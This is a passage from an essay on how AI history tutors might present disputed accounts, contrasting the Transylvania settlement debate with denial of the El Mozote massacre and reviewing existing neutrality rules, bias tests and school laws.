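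> People lived in Transylvania tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote about it, so neither the Romanians nor the Hungarians were first. Historians agree that the Dacians lived there when Rome conquered them in 106, that the Roman army and officials left in the 270s, and that the Hungarians reached the region around 895. They disagree about the centuries in between. Most Romanian historians think Latin-speakers stayed and became the Romanians. They point to Roman-style objects made after the army left, and to a Hungarian chronicle from about 1200 that describes a Romanian ruler there when the Hungarians came. Many Hungarian historians think the Romanians' ancestors arrived later, from south of the Danube. They reply that the chronicler wrote three centuries after the events, and that no older document mentions Romanians in Transylvania. Other historians think some Latin-speakers stayed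 and many more came later. Very little writing survives from those centuries, so the question may never have a certain answer.

Suppose a board of historians had listed three serious accounts: that the Latin-speakers stayed, that the Romanians' ancestors came later, and that both happened. The answers would then score as follows:

| Answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| National account | 1/3 | 1 |
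| Unweighted list | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Facts, views and evidence | 1 | 1 |

A bare list of the three serious accounts would also score 1 on both measures, but would give the pupil no way to choose between them. The board therefore needs to check separately whether an answer states the agreed facts first, names who holds each view and gives their main evidence. Raters can answer each question with a yes or no. Sorensen and colleagues likewise suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that models struggled to do this.

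The board's list could be slanted. If it split the later-migration account into three versions and listed the other account only once, a tutor that gave each entry one sentence would favour the Hungarian side while appearing fair. The board should merge close variants before anyone counts the accounts. It should also publish who proposed each account and who accepted it, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend for any test of this kind, and look for accounts that models rarely produce.

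### When one side denies a killing

Presenting several accounts works for Transylvania, but it would create false balance in an answer about El Mozote, because the evidence contradicts the Salvadoran military's claim that the dead were guerrillas. In 1992 forensic anthropologists uncovered 143 skeletons in a ruined building beside the village church, including those of 131 children under 12.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance to journalists' honest wish to show both sides, which serves readers well on matters of opinion but misleads them on verifiable facts. Someone has to judge the evidence before a checker can recognise false balance, because the same wording, "some historians think this, others think that", is accurate for Transylvania and wrong for El Mozote.

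A board could refuse equal treatment to a denial when all of the following are true:

- The dispute is about whether something happened, and not about how to judge it.
- Different kinds of evidence, such as human remains, documents and survivors' testimony, support the same conclusion.
- Investigators independent of both sides have examined the evidence and accept that conclusion.
- The denial doesn't explain the evidence.

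The military's account of El Mozote fails every criterion. Neither account of Transylvania fails them all, because the objects, the chronicle and the language don't clearly support one conclusion. The criteria should not include how many people believe a denial or whether a government believes it. The board should publish its reasoning for each case, since a ministry could otherwise use the same criteria to exclude accounts it merely dislikes.

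The tutor should then state the massacre as fact and, if it mentions the denial at all, present it as the military's claim and explain why the evidence contradicts it. Mentioning the denial carries some risk, because *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites research in which false claims swayed people even alongside a fact-check. But a pupil who has already heard the denial at home needs an answer to it, and the military's long refusal to admit the killings is part of the history. Some questions about El Mozote are still open, such as how far up the chain of command the orders came from, and the tutor can present several views on those.

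Current models sometimes produce false balance on documented events. Ortu and colleagues scored this separately in their study of revisionism. False balance accounted for 45 per cent of Grok-3-mini's failures and 29 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's. Multiplying by each model's failure rate gives roughly 5 and 3 per cent of everything the models wrote. Some of those texts answered requests for debate arguments, which partly called for giving both sides without a verdict, so the rate for plain questions may be lower.

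*High-Risk Memories*, the audit of AI accounts of wartime atrocities in Ukraine, found that the share of answers with moralising statements also varied substantially with the language of the prompt. Bing Chat included such statements less often than the other applications. Both it and ChatGPT ran on versions of GPT, so the model's version or the changes made for each application seem to matter as well.

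### Rules that already exist

Several neutrality rules could apply to a tutor, though they were written mainly with adults and domestic politics in mind. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to describe significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where there is no valid opposing view, models should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". This comes close to what a history tutor needs, but acceptance and evidence can conflict. Most Romanians accept the first account of Transylvania, but their acceptance is weaker evidence for it than archaeological finds such as Roman brooches.

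OpenAI has tested its models' compliance with the whole Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87 per cent of cases and the older GPT-4o in 72 per cent. The test has 596 prompts for 225 provisions, fewer than three each, and an OpenAI model grades the answers, so it reveals very little about how a model handles a border dispute. An outside test, *SpecEval* (2025), used 2,360 prompts to check 16 models against their makers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent compliance, and the company's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions.

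OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a more relevant test. It measures five faults, including "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate. OpenAI found this to be among the three most common forms of bias. The test has about 500 questions in American English, on topics drawn from US party platforms and cultural debates. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias, but this figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and computer code.

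Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposing prompts, such as a request for an essay supporting a party's health policy and a request for one against it. An AI grader checks whether the model put equal effort into both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 per cent of pairs, GPT-5 in 89 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in 66 per cent. But Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged an opposing view in only 35 per cent of its responses. A pupil usually asks one question and reads one answer, so most pupils could see only the side they asked about even if the model treats both sides equally.

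The paired method would also wrongly give full marks to a model that wrote equally good essays arguing that the El Mozote massacre did and did not happen. Graders also sometimes disagree about what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair even though one response, while polite and neutral, hadn't done what the prompt asked.

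The US Office of Management and Budget's purchasing rules come closest to having legal force over a model's neutrality. They require models bought by federal agencies to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, but not to present several accounts. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a tutor with an openly declared national slant might pass. The rules exempt models that agencies get under a free open-source licence, and they expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them. They would apply in a classroom only where a federal agency buys the tutor, for example for schools run by the US military.

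In England, the Education Act 1996 forbids state schools to promote partisan political views in teaching, and requires them to take reasonable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views on political issues. The Act predates AI tutors, but it covers teaching in any subject, so a school would presumably be responsible for a tutor it tells pupils to use. In 2007 a father challenged the government's decision to send a climate film, *An Inconvenient Truth*, to secondary schools. The High Court allowed schools to show it with guidance notes that corrected its errors, and interpreted "balanced" as fair and dispassionate. That interpretation would allow a tutor to reject a denial that the evidence contradicts.

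| Rule | Whom it binds | How anyone checks compliance | Foreign disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's objective point of view | OpenAI's models by default, but a tutor's operator can change it | OpenAI's own tests, with an AI grader | Covered, but the political test uses American topics |
| Anthropic's even-handedness | Claude on Anthropic's own platforms, but not customers who build on it | Paired prompts, with an AI grader | Covered, but the test is mainly about American politics |
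| US purchase rules | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | Suppliers' documents, users' reports and sometimes bias tests | Not excluded |
| English education law | State schools | Complaints, inspections and courts | Not excluded |

None of these rules would require an American supplier to have a Romanian tutor mention the Hungarian account. The European Convention's requirement of pluralistic teaching applies to the Romanian state, so the ministry would have to write it into its contract with the supplier.

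### What several accounts cost

The best answer on Transylvania is almost five times as long as the national account. Pupils in Estonia already complain that their app takes too long to get to the point, and some would stop reading before the second view. Shortening the answer is also risky, since the social media posts that scored badly in the tests by Ortu and colleagues were limited to 280 characters. A tutor could start with the agreed facts and one sentence on the disagreement, then offer the evidence to pupils who want it. The ministry would have to check the short version separately, because many pupils will read nothing else.

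Younger pupils may take "historians disagree" to mean that nobody knows anything, or that all opinions are equally good. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17, but these concern safe and age-appropriate behaviour, and a primary school would need guidance for younger children. It is probably enough to teach a ten-year-old that the Dacians, the Romans and the Hungarians arrived in that order, and to add a sentence saying that people still argue about what happened in between.

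Exams are a harder problem because many accept only one answer. If the Romanian exam requires the first account, a pupil who writes the balanced answer may lose marks, and a tutor that doesn't warn the pupil has failed at its job. The tutor can say which answer the exam requires and then explain what historians dispute. This is a simple use of steerable pluralism. Pupils revising the night before will probably remember only the required answer. Changing the mark scheme to accept any well-supported answer would do more for pluralism than any instruction to the tutor.

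Some states also restrict what schools may present. South Korea has guidelines on territory, and Japan has a rule on the government's own view. A tutor could tell pupils in either country that South Korea controls Dokdo, that Japan claims the islets as Takeshima, and that the 1951 peace treaty with Japan doesn't mention them. Reporting a claim wouldn't deny either country's sovereignty over the islets, but the Korean columnist who objected to the words "territorial dispute area" would probably disagree, and a cautious official might too.

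Laws against denial are easier to reconcile with a pluralism requirement. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, which would fail the evidence criteria anyway, and a tutor in Germany can still explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong. But Russia's law on "discrediting" the armed forces punishes people for an account of the war that the evidence supports, so a tutor there can't lawfully meet the requirement. At most it could tell pupils that the law has made it leave something out, as OpenAI promises ChatGPT will do in its localisation policy, and the Russian authorities might not allow even that.
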